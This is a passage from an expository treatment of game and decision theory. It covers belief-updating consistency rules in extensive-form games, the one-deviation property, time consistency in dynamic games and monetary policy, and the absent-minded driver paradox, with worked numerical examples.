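Strong rationalizability depends on what players believe after surprises, so the rules that link one belief to another might be expected to matter. Battigalli and colleagues compare three, which they illustrate with a game between Isa and Joe. Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe simultaneously chooses whether to quit or continue. If he quits, the game ends. If he continues, Isa sees this and either ends the game or goes on. If she goes on, Joe chooses *x* or *y* without knowing whether she first chose Left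 or Right. They always get the same payoff:

| Isa's first choice | Joe quits | Joe continues, Isa ends | Isa goes on, Joe picks *x* | Isa goes on, Joe picks *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| **Right** | 6.1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose Isa is certain that Joe will quit, but he continues. She now needs a new belief about whether he will pick *x* or *y*. After Left, she should end the game if she thinks the probability of *x* is at most two fifths, because going on is worth 5 times that probability. After Right, she should end it if she thinks the probability of *x* is at least one half. Can she plan to end the game in both cases?

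- **Forward consistency** requires Bayes' rule only from one of a player's information sets to a later one, and only if the earlier belief gave the later set positive probability. Isa may then give *x* a probability of one fifth after Left and three fifths after Right, so she can plan to end the game in both cases.
- **Standard consistency** makes beliefs about others depend only on information about others. Joe chose without seeing Isa's move, so she has learned the same thing about him in both cases and must hold the same belief. No single probability is both at most two fifths and at least one half, so the plan fails.
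- **Complete consistency** requires her beliefs about the others' strategies to come from a conditional probability system, which also covers facts that she could never learn during the game.

A second game shows how complete consistency differs from standard consistency. Joe picks *a*, *b*, *c* or *t*, and Isa, who is certain he picks *t*, picks two of the first three letters. If Joe's choice is one of her two, she learns that and nothing more. She might think *a* twice as likely as *b* if she learns that Joe chose *a* or *b*, *b* twice as likely as *c* if she learns that he chose *b* or *c*, and *c* twice as likely as *a* if she learns that he chose *a* or *c*. Standard consistency allows these beliefs because none of the three pieces of information implies another. Complete consistency rules them out, because if *a* is twice as likely as *b*, and *b* twice as likely as *c*, then *a* should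 be four times as likely as *c*.

The three rules also differ in the self-knowledge they require. Under forward consistency, Isa needs to know only her present belief and how she would update it, not what she would think after something she considers impossible. A player who works out a complete plan backwards from the end of the game does have to ask what she would think then, and in doing so she would naturally notice that her own move taught her nothing about Joe.

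### Why the choice of rule rarely affects behavior

The three rules allow different beliefs, but Battigalli and colleagues prove that they lead to the same strongly rationalizable behavior. In the first game, Joe gets at least 6 by quitting, so continuing can be worthwhile only if he hopes to get 8 by picking *y*. If Isa strongly believes that he is rational, she expects *y* whenever he continues, whichever rule her beliefs follow. She therefore chooses Right and goes on if she can. Joe foresees this, continues and picks *y*, and both get 8.

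The plan to end the game in both cases shows why. If Isa chooses Right, she never reaches the point after Left, so her belief there does not affect what she does. An observer sees only that she chooses Right and would end the game if Joe continued. A belief that gives *x* a probability of three fifths after either choice justifies the same behavior and satisfies all three rules.

The general proof works the same way. For any two information sets that a given strategy does not rule out, either one comes after the other and the forward rule already links their beliefs, or they reveal incompatible facts about what the other players have done and no rule links them. So one can always replace the beliefs at the information sets the strategy does rule out with others that make the whole system completely consistent, while preserving strong belief in the results of earlier rounds. The argument therefore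 holds in every round of the procedure. The same result holds for backward rationalizability when players see all past actions. It also holds for initial rationalizability, which assumes common belief in rationality only at the start of the game.

### Where the choice of rule matters

The equivalence can fail when players share assumptions about what somebody would believe after a surprise. This happens in the first game if the 6.1 is changed to 6 and two assumptions are common ground. The first is that Joe starts out certain that Isa will choose Left and end the game if he continues. The second is that Isa would be certain of *y* if she had chosen Left and Joe had continued. Joe therefore quits. Under forward consistency, Isa may choose Right and plan to end the game if Joe surprises her by continuing, because she may then fear *x*. Under standard consistency, her certainty of *y* after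 Left carries over to Right, so she would go on. Shared assumptions only about beliefs at the start of the game do not cause this problem.

It can also fail for an analyst who does not know which assumptions the players share and wants a prediction that covers all the possibilities. This analyst looks for self-sustaining sets of strategies. Each strategy in a player's set must be optimal for a player who strongly believes that the others play strategies from their own sets, and no strategy outside the player's set may be optimal under those same beliefs.

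The rules differ on that last condition. A forward consistent belief can make a combination of strategies optimal that no standard belief allows. For example, if 6.1 is replaced by 6, Isa's belief that *x* is unlikely after Left and likely after Right makes ending the game her only good reply in both cases. A standard belief can justify ending the game after Left or after Right, but not both.

Battigalli and colleagues add two moves to the game to show that the prediction for Joe can differ between forward and standard consistency. Isa gets a third initial choice, which is certain to do worse than another, and Joe gets a reply that makes sense only if he suspects she made that choice. Under forward consistency, Isa's set can contain only two plans, ending the game after Left and ending it after Right. If she goes on instead, no plan in her set explains it, so Joe may suspect the bad choice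 and use the new reply. Under standard consistency, any belief that makes her end the game after Left would make her go on after Right, so her set must also include going on after Right. Joe can then explain her going on without suspecting the bad choice, and he never uses the reply.

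## What goes wrong when conjectures are not updated consistently?

The three rules in the previous section differ in how they treat surprises, but they all require a player to use Bayes' rule when she goes from one of her turns to a later one that she thought possible. She can break this requirement by changing her belief when she has learned nothing, or by keeping it when she has learned something. Either mistake can make it seem that no single change would improve a bad plan.

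### A belief that changes without news

An opponent secretly chooses X or Y. A player who hasn't seen his choice can Stop, for a payoff of 1, or Go. If she goes, she chooses between A, which pays 3 if he chose X, and B, which pays 2 if he chose Y. Both pay 0 otherwise. Before her first move, she gives X probability 0.9. After choosing Go, she gives X probability 0.1, although nothing has happened except her own move, which is no evidence about his.

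| Plan | Worth by her belief at the start | Worth by her belief after Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 1 | no longer available |
| **Go, A** | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| **Go, B** | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |

Consider the plan "Stop, B", in which she stops but would choose B if she went. Each move is optimal when tested alone. After Go, B is worth 1.8 and A is worth 0.3. At the start, given that she would choose B later, stopping is worth 1 and going is worth 0.2. Yet under her initial belief, changing both moves would raise her payoff from 1 to 2.7.

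Mailath's example in the second section also needed two changes at the start, but testing single moves would have revealed the mistake because the player's planned last move was bad in itself. In this game, testing single moves reveals no mistake. Graf and colleagues give a similar example, in which a change at a player's later information set lowers her expected payoff from 2 to 0 under the belief she holds there, but raises it from 1 to 2 under her earlier belief.

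Testing one move at a time treats the player as two people with the same payoffs, one deciding whether to go and the other choosing between A and B. If the first thinks X likely and the second thinks it unlikely, "Stop, B" is a sensible outcome between them, but it is a poor plan for one person. If she foresees her change of mind, she stops, and at the start she would give up as much as 1.7 to be able to commit herself to A. If she doesn't foresee it, she goes in expecting 2.7 and then switches to B, which was worth only 0.2 under her initial belief. She has no sequentially rational plan with these beliefs, because "Go, A" is optimal under her initial belief and B is optimal under her later one.

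The error does harm in this game only if it shifts her belief far enough to change her choice. She prefers B after going only if she gives X a probability below 0.4, so she would still have chosen A if her belief had drifted from 0.9 to 0.5.

A bookmaker can turn the shift into a certain profit. Before she moves, he sells her a ticket that pays 1 if the opponent chose X. She thinks 0.90 is a fair price and pays it. After she moves, she thinks the ticket is worth 0.10, so he buys it back at that price. She has lost 0.80 whatever the opponent chose. The bookmaker only needs to know that her belief will fall.

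### A belief that ignores news

In another game, a player believes with probability 0.9 that her opponent is cooperative. He then makes a suspicious move, which a cooperative opponent would make with probability 0.2 and an uncooperative one with probability 0.8. She can trust him, for a payoff of 1 if he is cooperative and −3 if he is not, or refuse, for a payoff of 0.

Her odds on a cooperative opponent were 9 to 1. The move is four times as likely to come from an uncooperative one, so the odds should fall to 9 to 4, a probability of 9/13 or about 0.69. Trusting him is then worth

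9/13 − 3 × 4/13 = −3/13,

or about −0.23. It is worth more than refusing only if he is cooperative with probability above 3/4. If she doesn't update, she thinks trust is worth 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, and trusts him.

Her figure of 0.6 is correct as an average over his possible moves. She should expect the suspicious move with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Otherwise he makes a reassuring move, which should raise her probability from 0.9 to about 0.97, and trusting him is then worth about 0.89. Her mistake is to keep using the average after she has seen which move he made. If she trusted him only after the reassuring move, her expected payoff would be 0.66 overall instead of 0.6.

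Checking one move at a time can also miss this mistake. Suppose that she can stop for 0.63 before he moves, and that she plans to do so but would trust him after either move if she went on. With her belief stuck at 0.9, trusting him looks worth 0.6 after either move and refusing looks worth 0. Stopping for 0.63 also looks better than going on for 0.6, so no change to a single move looks profitable. But by her initial belief and what she thinks each type of opponent does, going on and refusing only after the suspicious move is worth 0.66.

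A player can be right to keep a belief after new information. If she was certain from the outset that her opponent was cooperative, she should remain certain after he makes a suspicious move that cooperative opponents sometimes make. She gave zero probability to his being uncooperative, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

The bookmaker needs a longer scheme to profit from a belief that doesn't move:

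- Before the opponent moves, she sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays 1 if the opponent is cooperative. They agree to cancel the sale unless he makes the suspicious move. The fair price is 9/13, or about 0.692.
- She also pays 0.054 for a ticket that pays 0.208 after the suspicious move. Since she gives that move probability 0.26, this price is fair too.
- If the suspicious move comes, she buys back the first ticket for 0.90, because she still gives a cooperative opponent probability 0.9.

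She loses the 0.054 she paid for the second ticket whether the move is suspicious or reassuring. After a suspicious move, she loses 0.208 on the first ticket and gets 0.208 from the second. After a reassuring move, they cancel the first sale and the second ticket pays nothing.

She would have been safe if she had updated. A ticket on a cooperative opponent, bought for 0.90, would be worth 0.69 to her after the suspicious move and 0.97 after the reassuring one. Weighted by the probabilities of those moves, 0.26 and 0.74, the average is 0.90. The bookmaker can't tell in advance which way her belief will move, so he can't guarantee himself a profit.

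### Does a sure loss prove irrationality?

Philosophers call such a series of bets a diachronic Dutch book, and some take it as proof that a rational person must update by Bayes' rule. *Against dynamic consistency* (DiGiovanni) is sceptical of this argument and draws on Hedden's (2015) idea of time-slice rationality, in which a person at different times is not, in principle, a single decision-maker. If the player were replaced by two neighbours, one who gives X probability 0.9 and one who gives it 0.1, the bookmaker could make the same 0.80 by selling a bet on X to the first and buying it from the second, and we wouldn't call either neighbour irrational.

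The argument is less useful to someone analysing a game, who has to judge whole plans. If a player disagrees with her earlier self, testing her plan one move at a time can give the wrong answer, whether or not the disagreement is irrational.

### The one-deviation property

Testing a plan one move at a time greatly reduces the number of checks. A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 1,024 pure strategies, but a given plan has only ten single changes to test. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (Perea y Monsuwé, 2002) states exactly what this shortcut requires. An assessment has the one-deviation property if, for all possible payoffs at the end points, a player who cannot gain by changing her action at any single information set also cannot gain by changing it at several.

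The one-shot deviation principle comes from David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, which solves decision problems over time by working backward. Blackwell's problem had only one decision-maker, but Ray explains in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* that the principle carries over to games because each player faces an ordinary maximisation problem once the other players' strategies are fixed. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) describe the agreement between backward induction and subgame perfection in finite games of perfect information as essentially the same principle.

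Ray's version assumes that the player's preferences are consistent over time, meaning that if two courses of play share a beginning, she ranks them the same way at the start as at the point where they separate. It also assumes that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Finite trees with payoffs at the end points and infinite problems with discounted payoffs satisfy both assumptions.

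The second assumption matters only when play can go on forever. Suppose a player gets 1 if she never stops and 0 if she ever does. If she plans to stop at every opportunity, continuing any finite number of times gains her nothing, but continuing forever would give her 1.

The proof for finite problems removes changes one at a time. Suppose a plan passes every test of a single change, but some set of changes would improve it. The last of these changes doesn't help the player at the point where she would make it, so undoing it leaves her no worse off there. By the first assumption, she is no worse off at the start either, so the remaining changes still improve the plan. We can repeat this until only one change is left. That change would have to improve the plan, which contradicts the plan having passed every test, so no such set of changes can exist.

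In the game with X and Y, this argument fails at its first step. If the player starts from "Go, A" and switches from A back to B, her expected payoff rises by 1.5 under her belief after Go, but falls from 2.7 to 0.2 under her belief at the start.

The problem can't arise in the games in Battigalli's (2026) *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, because everyone sees all past moves and a player's conjecture states what the others will do next after every possible sequence of moves. Battigalli shows that in finite games, testing single moves, calculating backward from the end and comparing whole plans all select the same strategies. He regards backward calculation as the basic notion of rational planning and describes it as a kind of equilibrium within one person who can predict her own later choices. It agrees with the comparison of whole plans because players maximise expected payoffs.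 People who dislike unknown probabilities may not maximise expected payoffs, and according to *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* by Galanis (2019), their preferences must violate either dynamic consistency or another property that backward induction relies on.

### Which beliefs make the shortcut safe?

When past moves are hidden, the consistency that Ray assumes has to come from the player's beliefs. Full consistency is enough for the one-shot-deviation principle to hold, but Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, showed that a weaker condition, pre-consistency, also suffices. Roughly, it requires a player's beliefs at successive information sets to follow from one another by Bayes' rule, without appealing to small mistakes. Perea y Monsuwé weakened it further, to updating consistency, and proved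 that this is both sufficient and necessary. The result also extends to rationalizability.

Watson states a closely related condition, minimal consistency, in terms of strategies. It applies to any two consecutive information sets of the same player. If her belief at the earlier one gives positive probability to the other players using strategies that allow the later one to be reached, she must update her belief about their strategies by Bayes' rule. If it gives such strategies probability zero, she may form any new belief about what the others are playing. In both cases, she must keep her own plan for her remaining turns. Minimal consistency applies the previous section's forward consistency to a player who has such a plan. According to Watson, updating consistency is slightly weaker but has the same implications for outcomes.

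To see why this is enough, let *h* be one of a player's information sets and *h*′ a later one. Suppose she considers changing her action only at *h*′. If her belief at *h*′ follows from her belief at *h*, then

gain judged at *h* = P(*h*′ given *h*) × gain judged at *h*′,

where P(*h*′ given *h*) is the probability she gives at *h* to reaching *h*′ under her plan. A probability is never negative, so a change that doesn't help at *h*′ can't help when she judges it at *h*. This supplies the missing step in the proof above.

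The trust game illustrates the formula. If she goes on and has updated correctly, refusing after the suspicious move instead of trusting raises her expected payoff by 3/13 at that point. The move has probability 0.26, so at the start the change is worth 0.26 × 3/13 = 0.06, which is the difference between 0.66 and 0.6. If her belief stays at 0.9, the change is still worth 0.06 at the start, but after the move she judges it to be a loss of 0.6. Her two judgments have opposite signs because she uses different odds for each.

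The condition is necessary because even a tiny mismatch in beliefs matters under some payoffs. Suppose the player gives X probability 0.51 before going and 0.49 afterward, again without learning anything new. A pays 100 if the opponent chose X, B pays 100 if he chose Y, and Stop pays 50. After Go, she thinks B is worth 51 and A 49, so she plans B. At the start, she thinks going and choosing B is worth 49, so she stops. "Stop, B" therefore passes both single tests, but "Go, A" is worth 51 under her initial belief. Whenever the two probabilities differ, some payoffs have this effect. Perea y Monsuwé's definition covers all possible payoffs, so it also counts the harmless change from 0.9 to 0.5 as a violation.

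Testing one move at a time isn't safe under weak consistency alone. In the game with X and Y, suppose the opponent's strategy chooses X with probability 0.9. If the player plans to stop, play never reaches her second choice, so weak consistency lets her hold any belief there, including a probability of 0.1 for X. An analyst who requires only weak consistency and tests one move at a time will therefore accept "Stop, B". But this plan isn't part of any Nash equilibrium, since "Go, A" earns 2.7 against the same opponent. The full definition of sequential rationality, which compares whole plans, rejects it. Watson defines sequential rationality by single changes of action, and minimal consistency makes his definition equivalent to the full one.

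### What a true surprise allows

Minimal consistency lets a player adopt any belief after an event to which she gave probability zero. This can't cause the same problem, because P(*h*′ given *h*) is then zero. Any gain she would make at *h*′ counts as zero when judged at *h*, so the two judgments can't conflict.

Suppose that, in the game with X and Y, the opponent moves after the player goes. He can quit, which gives her 0.5, or play on, and then she chooses between A and B as before. She is certain that he will quit. At the start, going is worth 0.5 to her whether she plans A or B, so she stops and gets 1. If she does go and he plays on, she may change her probability for X from 0.9 to 0.1 and choose B. Both at the start and after he plays on, she now sees no way to improve on the plan "Stop, B", even by changing both choices.

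She also has a reason to change her mind that she lacked in the original game. His decision to play on has proved her conjecture about him wrong, and her 0.9 was part of that conjecture. A surprised player needs what Battigalli calls a "brand new conjecture".

The bookmaker has no sure profit here either. He can sell her a ticket on X for 0.90, refundable if the opponent quits, and buy it back for 0.10 if the opponent plays on. She loses 0.80 only if the opponent plays on, which she thought impossible. If the opponent quits, neither she nor the bookmaker gains anything. She has still taken a risk for no return, which gives her some reason to consider in advance what she would learn from a surprise.

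Once she has formed a new belief, she must update it by Bayes' rule as usual. Suppose an unexpected event leads the player in the trust game to lower her probability of a cooperative opponent to 0.5. If he then makes the suspicious move, the probability must fall to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2,

and trust is worth 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2. Nor may her belief change merely because she herself has moved. If the original choice between Stop and Go came after a surprise, a drift from 0.9 to 0.1 would do the same damage there as it does at the start of the game.

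The requirement links a player's belief only to her beliefs later on the same line of play. In the game between Isa and Joe from the previous section, Isa could fear one reply from Joe if she had gone Right and a different one if she had gone Left. Battigalli and colleagues show that, when players see all past actions, forward consistency lets a player's belief about others depend on her own last move only if someone else moved at the same time and did something to which she had given probability zero. This can't happen in games with perfect information, where players never move simultaneously. When it does happen, the one-deviation property still holds. Isa can't get from the point after Left to the point after Right, so she never judges a choice at one by the belief she would hold at the other. At the start she judges both choices, but she is certain that Joe will quit, so neither affects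 the value of her plan.

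## Is a plan made at the start still right later?

Even a player who updates by Bayes' rule may reach a later turn and no longer want to do what she planned. Researchers who study games over many periods call a plan time consistent if this doesn't happen. Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, gives two versions of the idea, which come from a 1989 paper by the control theorist Tamer Başar:

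- **Weak time consistency** means that if everybody has followed the solution so far, the rest of it still solves the game that remains, at every stage.
- **Strong time consistency** means that the rest of it solves the remaining game whatever the players did before.

A weakly consistent plan stays right as long as everyone follows it, but it may stop being right after somebody departs from it. Without weak consistency, a plan can stop being right even if everyone has followed it.

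### Two towns and a lake

Models in this field usually summarise the current situation in a state, such as the size of a fish stock. With open-loop information, players know only the starting state, so their plans can depend only on time. With feedback information, they observe the current state and can respond to it.

A small game in Başar (2026), *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, shows the difference. One can picture it as two towns, A and B, cleaning a lake that holds 28 tonnes of waste. Both towns can remove waste in the first year, but only A can in the second. Each town's cost is the square of the tonnage left at the end, plus the square of each amount it removes.

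If plans depend only on time, then in equilibrium A removes 7 tonnes each year and B removes 7 in the first, which leaves 7. Removing slightly more would cost either town exactly as much as it would save. A's total cost is 147 and B's is 98.

After the first year, 14 tonnes remain, as both towns expected. If A now removes *r* tonnes, its remaining cost is *r*² + (14 − *r*)², which is lowest when *r* is 7. A's plan is still right, so the equilibrium is weakly consistent. But suppose B had removed only 1 tonne in the first year, leaving 20. A's plan to remove 7 would then cost 49 + 169 = 218, while removing 10 would cost only 200. The equilibrium is not strongly consistent, because a plan that depends only on time cannot adjust to an unexpected state.

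If A can't measure the lake, it can't know that it should adjust. If it can, its plan to remove 7 tonnes regardless resembles the incumbent's empty threat in the entry game. The plan is still part of a Nash equilibrium, because B has no reason to remove less if it expects A to remove 7 whatever happens. Once B realises that A will remove half of whatever is left, B removes less. In the strongly consistent equilibrium, A removes 8 tonnes and B only 4 in the first year. A then removes half of the remaining 16. A's cost rises from 147 to 192 and B's falls from 98 to 80, so A would be better off if B knew that A could not measure the lake.

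When players can observe and remember past states, this game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Başar found that if small random disturbances to the state make every level of waste possible, only the strongly consistent equilibrium remains as the disturbances shrink to zero. He submitted this result in August 1974. Selten's paper on trembling-hand perfection, submitted a month later, uses small mistakes by the players in a similar way.

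Strategies that respond to the state can also lack strong consistency. In an example from Buratto (2023), *Time consistency and Stackelberg games*, several players can push a quantity up or down over time, starting from 0. Each player wants to minimise her loss, which is the square of her own effort, added up over time, plus the square of the quantity's final distance from 0. Suppose that everyone's rule is to push at a rate equal to the quantity. At 0 nobody pushes and everyone's loss is zero, so the rule is weakly consistent. But if the quantity were ever 1, the rule would have the players push it further away from 0. With two players, the strongly consistent rule is for each player to push the quantity back towards 0 at a rate equal to the quantity divided by 1 + 3 × the time left.

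### What hidden moves change

When all players observe the state, and past moves matter only through it, a subgame starts at every stage from every possible state. Strong consistency requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in each of these subgames, as subgame perfection does. *On the Volatility of Optimal Control Policies*, a 2020 paper, notes that weak consistency does not imply subgame perfection.

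This link fails when moves are hidden. Başar describes a game in which one player observes the state and the other knows only its initial value. Random disturbances again leave a single equilibrium, but it is neither strongly consistent nor subgame perfect. If B removed only 1 tonne by mistake and A could not measure the lake, B would know that 20 tonnes remained while A still assumed 14. They would disagree about which game remained, so we could not test whether their strategies solved it.

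One can still ask whether each player's remaining plan is best given what she believes about the state. Sequential rationality requires this at every information set, on or off the path, so it is the counterpart of strong consistency. The counterpart of weak consistency requires it only on the path, with beliefs from Bayes' rule. A profile meets this weaker requirement exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, as explained in an earlier section.

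| | On the path | Off the path as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone observes the state** | Weak time consistency | Strong time consistency, or subgame perfection |
| **Some moves are hidden** | Nash equilibrium | Sequential rationality at every information set |

In a Nash equilibrium, a player's plan stays right at every turn she thinks she may reach, because any change that would help her there would also be worth planning at the start.

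This argument assumes, among other things, that the player's beliefs follow Bayes' rule and that her preferences stay the same. The previous section showed what happens when the first assumption fails. Robert Strotz dropped the second in 1955, in work that *On stochastic control problems with higher-order moments* (2024) describes. Suppose someone values any delayed reward at half its amount. She prefers 12 in eleven days to 10 in ten days, because they are worth 6 and 5 to her now. On the tenth day she prefers 10 at once to 12 a day later, which is still worth 6 to her. Her beliefs play no part in this reversal. The usual remedy is to treat her future selves as separate players and look for a plan that none of them wants to change.

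The argument also assumes that the other players' conjectures don't depend on her plan, that she remembers what she has done, and that she has a single probability for each event. If any one of these assumptions fails, her plan can stop being optimal on the path of play, even if her preferences haven't changed.

### A promise that works too well

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed how a plan can fail because it influences what other people expect. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they argued that planning an economy differs from controlling a machine because it is "a game against rational economic agents".

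Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, turned one of their examples into an explicit game. A central bank chooses inflation *p*, and the public forms an expectation *e* without seeing that choice. Each point of inflation above what the public expected lowers unemployment by one point. Without such surprises, unemployment is 4 points above the bank's target. Suppose the bank's loss is

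½ [*p*² + ½ (*p* − *e* − 4)²],

so that it dislikes both inflation and unemployment that misses the target. The public has the same preferences.

If the bank promises zero inflation and people believe it, *e* is 0. Keeping the promise gives the bank a loss of 4. But the bank's best choice for any given *e* is *p* = (*e* + 4)/3, which is 4/3 when *e* is 0, and breaking the promise this way reduces the loss to 8/3. People who understand the bank's position won't believe the promise. They wouldn't settle on expecting 4/3 either, because the bank would then choose 16/9, and so on. The bank wants to deliver exactly what people expect only when they expect 2.

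| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment above target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank keeps a promise that people believe | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The bank breaks a promise that people believe | 0 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| Equilibrium without a binding promise | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| People expect 2 and the bank chooses 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

In equilibrium, unemployment is the same as when the bank makes a promise and keeps it, but inflation is higher, so the loss is 6 instead of 4. The bank can't reduce this loss by lowering inflation while people still expect 2. If it delivers 0, unemployment rises and the loss is 9.

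When the bank makes its plan, it takes into account that promising zero inflation will lower expected inflation. By the time it acts, expectations are fixed, and its action can no longer affect them. The promise is therefore not even weakly time consistent, because the bank wants to break it once everyone has believed it. The incumbent's threat in the entry game is different, because if the entrant believes it, the incumbent never has to carry it out.

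Kydland and Prescott gave other examples. A government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain may say that it will not protect them. But once the houses are built, it will prefer to build dams, so people who foresee this build there anyway. Similarly, a government wants to offer patents to encourage inventions, but once an invention exists, the government would do better to let everybody use it. In both cases the government's later choice is sensible by itself, and the damage comes from people expecting it.

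Engineers met the same problem in Stackelberg games, where a leader announces a plan and followers respond to it. Simaan and Cruz found in 1973 that the leader's best plan at the start may not be best later. *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) shows that the problem can arise whether the plan depends only on time or also on the state.

Buratto compares two followers to show when a leader's initial plan is still right later. One follower dislikes every extra unit of the state equally, so his best move depends only on how much time is left. Because the leader's later moves can't influence it, her best plan is time consistent. The other follower dislikes extra units more when the state is already high. His best move depends on where the leader will take the state later, so she announces later moves partly to influence him. Once he has acted, she no longer has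 that reason to carry them out.

Barro and Gordon argue that zero inflation and 2 percent inflation are answers to different problems. Zero is the answer if the bank can bind itself, because its later temptation then doesn't matter, but it isn't an equilibrium if the bank can't. A binding promise changes the rules of the game, as the incumbent's contract does in the entry game. Barro and Gordon therefore object when economists call zero the "optimal but time-inconsistent" solution and 2 percent the "suboptimal but time-consistent" one, as they often do, because these labels make the two sound like rival answers to one problem.

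The bank may also keep its word to protect its reputation. Suppose the same situation recurs every year without a known end, and people expect 0 until the bank breaks its promise, after which they always expect 2. Breaking the promise saves 4 − 8/3 = 4/3 this year and costs 2 in every later year. If the bank counts each year's loss as *d* times that of the year before, it keeps the promise when

4/3 ≤ 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

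that is, when *d* is at least 0.4. If people go back to trusting the bank after only one year, *d* must be at least 2/3.

In a second paper from 1983, Barro and Gordon found that fear of losing its reputation can hold a policymaker to some rules, but generally not to the ideal one. In the example, suppose people withdraw their trust for one year and *d* is 1/2. Breaking a promise of 0 gains the bank 4/3 now and loses it only 1 later, so the bank would break it. The bank can just keep a promise of 2/7, because the gain from breaking it and the later loss are both 48/49. Reputation has no effect if the last year is known in advance. The bank would choose 2 in that year whatever it had done before, so it would have no trust to protect in the year before, and so on back to the start.

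### The driver who forgets

Even without other players, a plan can fail if the player forgets. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Both exits therefore lie in a single information set, which perfect recall would not allow.

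He can't plan to do different things at the two exits. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he never does, he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability *c* at each exit, his expected payoff is

4*c*(1 − *c*) + *c*² = 4*c* − 3*c*²,

which is highest at *c* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he arrives at an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so over many trips 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 of his arrivals are at the first. He has learned nothing unexpected, since he knew he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein show that whether he should change his plan depends on what he assumes about the other exit.

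**His choice governs both exits.** If he assumes that whatever he decides now he will also do at the other exit, his expected payoff is

0.6 × (4*c* − 3*c*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*c*) = 1.6 + 1.2*c* − 1.8*c*².

This is 1.6 at *c* = 2/3 but 1.8 at *c* = 1/3, so he wants to exit more often than he planned. If he changes his plan, his belief about where he is changes too. The only plan he would then stick to is to continue with probability 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the original plan's 4/3.

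**The other exit's choice stays fixed.** Now he assumes that at the other exit he will follow, or has followed, the original plan. Exiting gives him

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

If he continues, he gets 1 if this is the second exit. If it is the first, he will exit at the next one with probability 1/3, which gives him an average of 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

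He is indifferent, so he has no reason to change his plan. No other probability of continuing passes this test.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver faces different considerations at the bar and on the road, but that this creates no inconsistency. They argued that he should treat his choice at the other exit as fixed, because he controls only his choice at the exit in front of him. In equilibrium he follows the same strategy at both exits, but changing his choice at one doesn't change his choice at the other.

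The arithmetic supports them. If the driver's choice governs both exits, the first formula counts his action at the second exit twice, once when he imagines being there and once when he imagines being at the first exit and looks ahead. This is why changing to *c* = 1/3 seems to gain him 0.2, although it would lower the value of the trip from 4/3 to 1. A driver who thinks his two choices will always match can avoid the error by evaluating the whole trip, which again gives *c* = 2/3.

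The test with the other choice fixed also depends on the belief of 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another way to form beliefs, which splits each trip's probability equally among the exits that the driver reaches on it. A trip that ends at the first exit has probability 1/3. The other trips have probability 2/3, split equally between the two exits. The first exit therefore has probability 2/3, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so the original plan fails the test. But such beliefs can cost him money. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether he passes one checkpoint or two, and that he can't tell them apart. Under this rule he thinks at every checkpoint that the one-checkpoint trip has probability one half, so he accepts a bet, offered at each checkpoint, that pays him 1.10 on that trip and costs him 1 on the other. On the longer trip he accepts it twice, so he either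 wins 1.10 or loses 2, with equal probability.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, also considers ordinary forgetting, where nobody passes the same information set twice. In a simplified version of his example, a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and can keep a payoff of 2 or give it up to choose between Left and Right later, when she will have forgotten the result. Left gives her 5 after heads, Right gives her 6 after tails, and the wrong choice gives her nothing. Her best plan is to keep the 2 after heads, and to give it up and choose Right after tails, for an average of 4.

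When the coin shows heads, she might wish to go on and choose Left for a payoff of 5. Under Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, this makes her plan time inconsistent. Battigalli objects that she couldn't carry out the change. Later, she would remember her plan but not the coin, conclude that it had shown tails, and choose Right, which would give her 0. He therefore proposes constrained time consistency, under which a player who reconsiders her plan at one turn expects to follow the original plan at any later turn that the original plan could reach. With perfect recall, this is the same as ordinary time consistency. Without perfect recall, every optimal plan is still constrained time consistent.

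Some plans that are not optimal also pass. Suppose she plans to go on only after heads and then choose Left, which gives her an average of 3.5. She has no reason to go on after tails, since she would choose Left and get nothing. To reach the better plan, she would have to change what she does after heads, after tails and at the final choice, all at once.

Piccione and Rubinstein found both assumptions about the other exit intuitive and neither always valid. They still thought that committing to the plan made at the bar was obviously right. The choice of assumption also matters in games. If players reconsider their plans on the assumption that a change applies everywhere in an information set, some games with forgetful players have no sequentially rational equilibrium.

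### Bets on an unfamiliar urn

The third assumption was that a player has a single probability for each event. Daniel Ellsberg challenged it in 1961 with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The player can win $90 by betting on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

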